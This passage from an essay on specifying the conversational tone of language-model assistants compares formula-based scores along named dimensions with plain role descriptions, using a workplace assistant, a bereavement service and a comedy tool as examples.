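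Suppose a woman preparing slides with the workplace assistant mentions that she has just learned by email that she is losing her job. Her situation might now score 4 for Duty, 1 for pOsitivity, 7 for Negativity and 3 for Deception. The formulas give 0 for humour, 2 for directness and 4 for initiative, almost the same as for the bereavement service. The developer did not need to write a rule about job loss, and a tone based on the label "workplace assistant" would have been wrong.

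A good model might respond just as well without any formulas. Leibo and colleagues point out that a developer can tell a cleaning robot based on a language model to act as a human janitor would, and it will treat a stray phone, but not a sweet wrapper, as probably belonging to someone. The instruction "Speak as an experienced bereavement volunteer would" is shorter than a table of scores and also covers situations the table doesn't list. Language models already predict many everyday norms well without a taxonomy, so the developer may gain little by spelling those norms out.

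However, a specification is easier to inspect or change if it uses dimensions rather than role descriptions. If two developers disagree about how an experienced volunteer would speak, they may take a long time to find out why. With the formulas, one of them can say that a humour score of 4 is too high for the workplace assistant and propose raising the weight of Duty from 1 to 1.5. They can calculate at once that this lowers the score to 3 there, leaves it at 9 for the comedy tool, and raises it from 0 to 0.5 for the bereavement service. Replacing "experienced" with "professional" in a role description might have larger effects, and they would have to run the model to find them.
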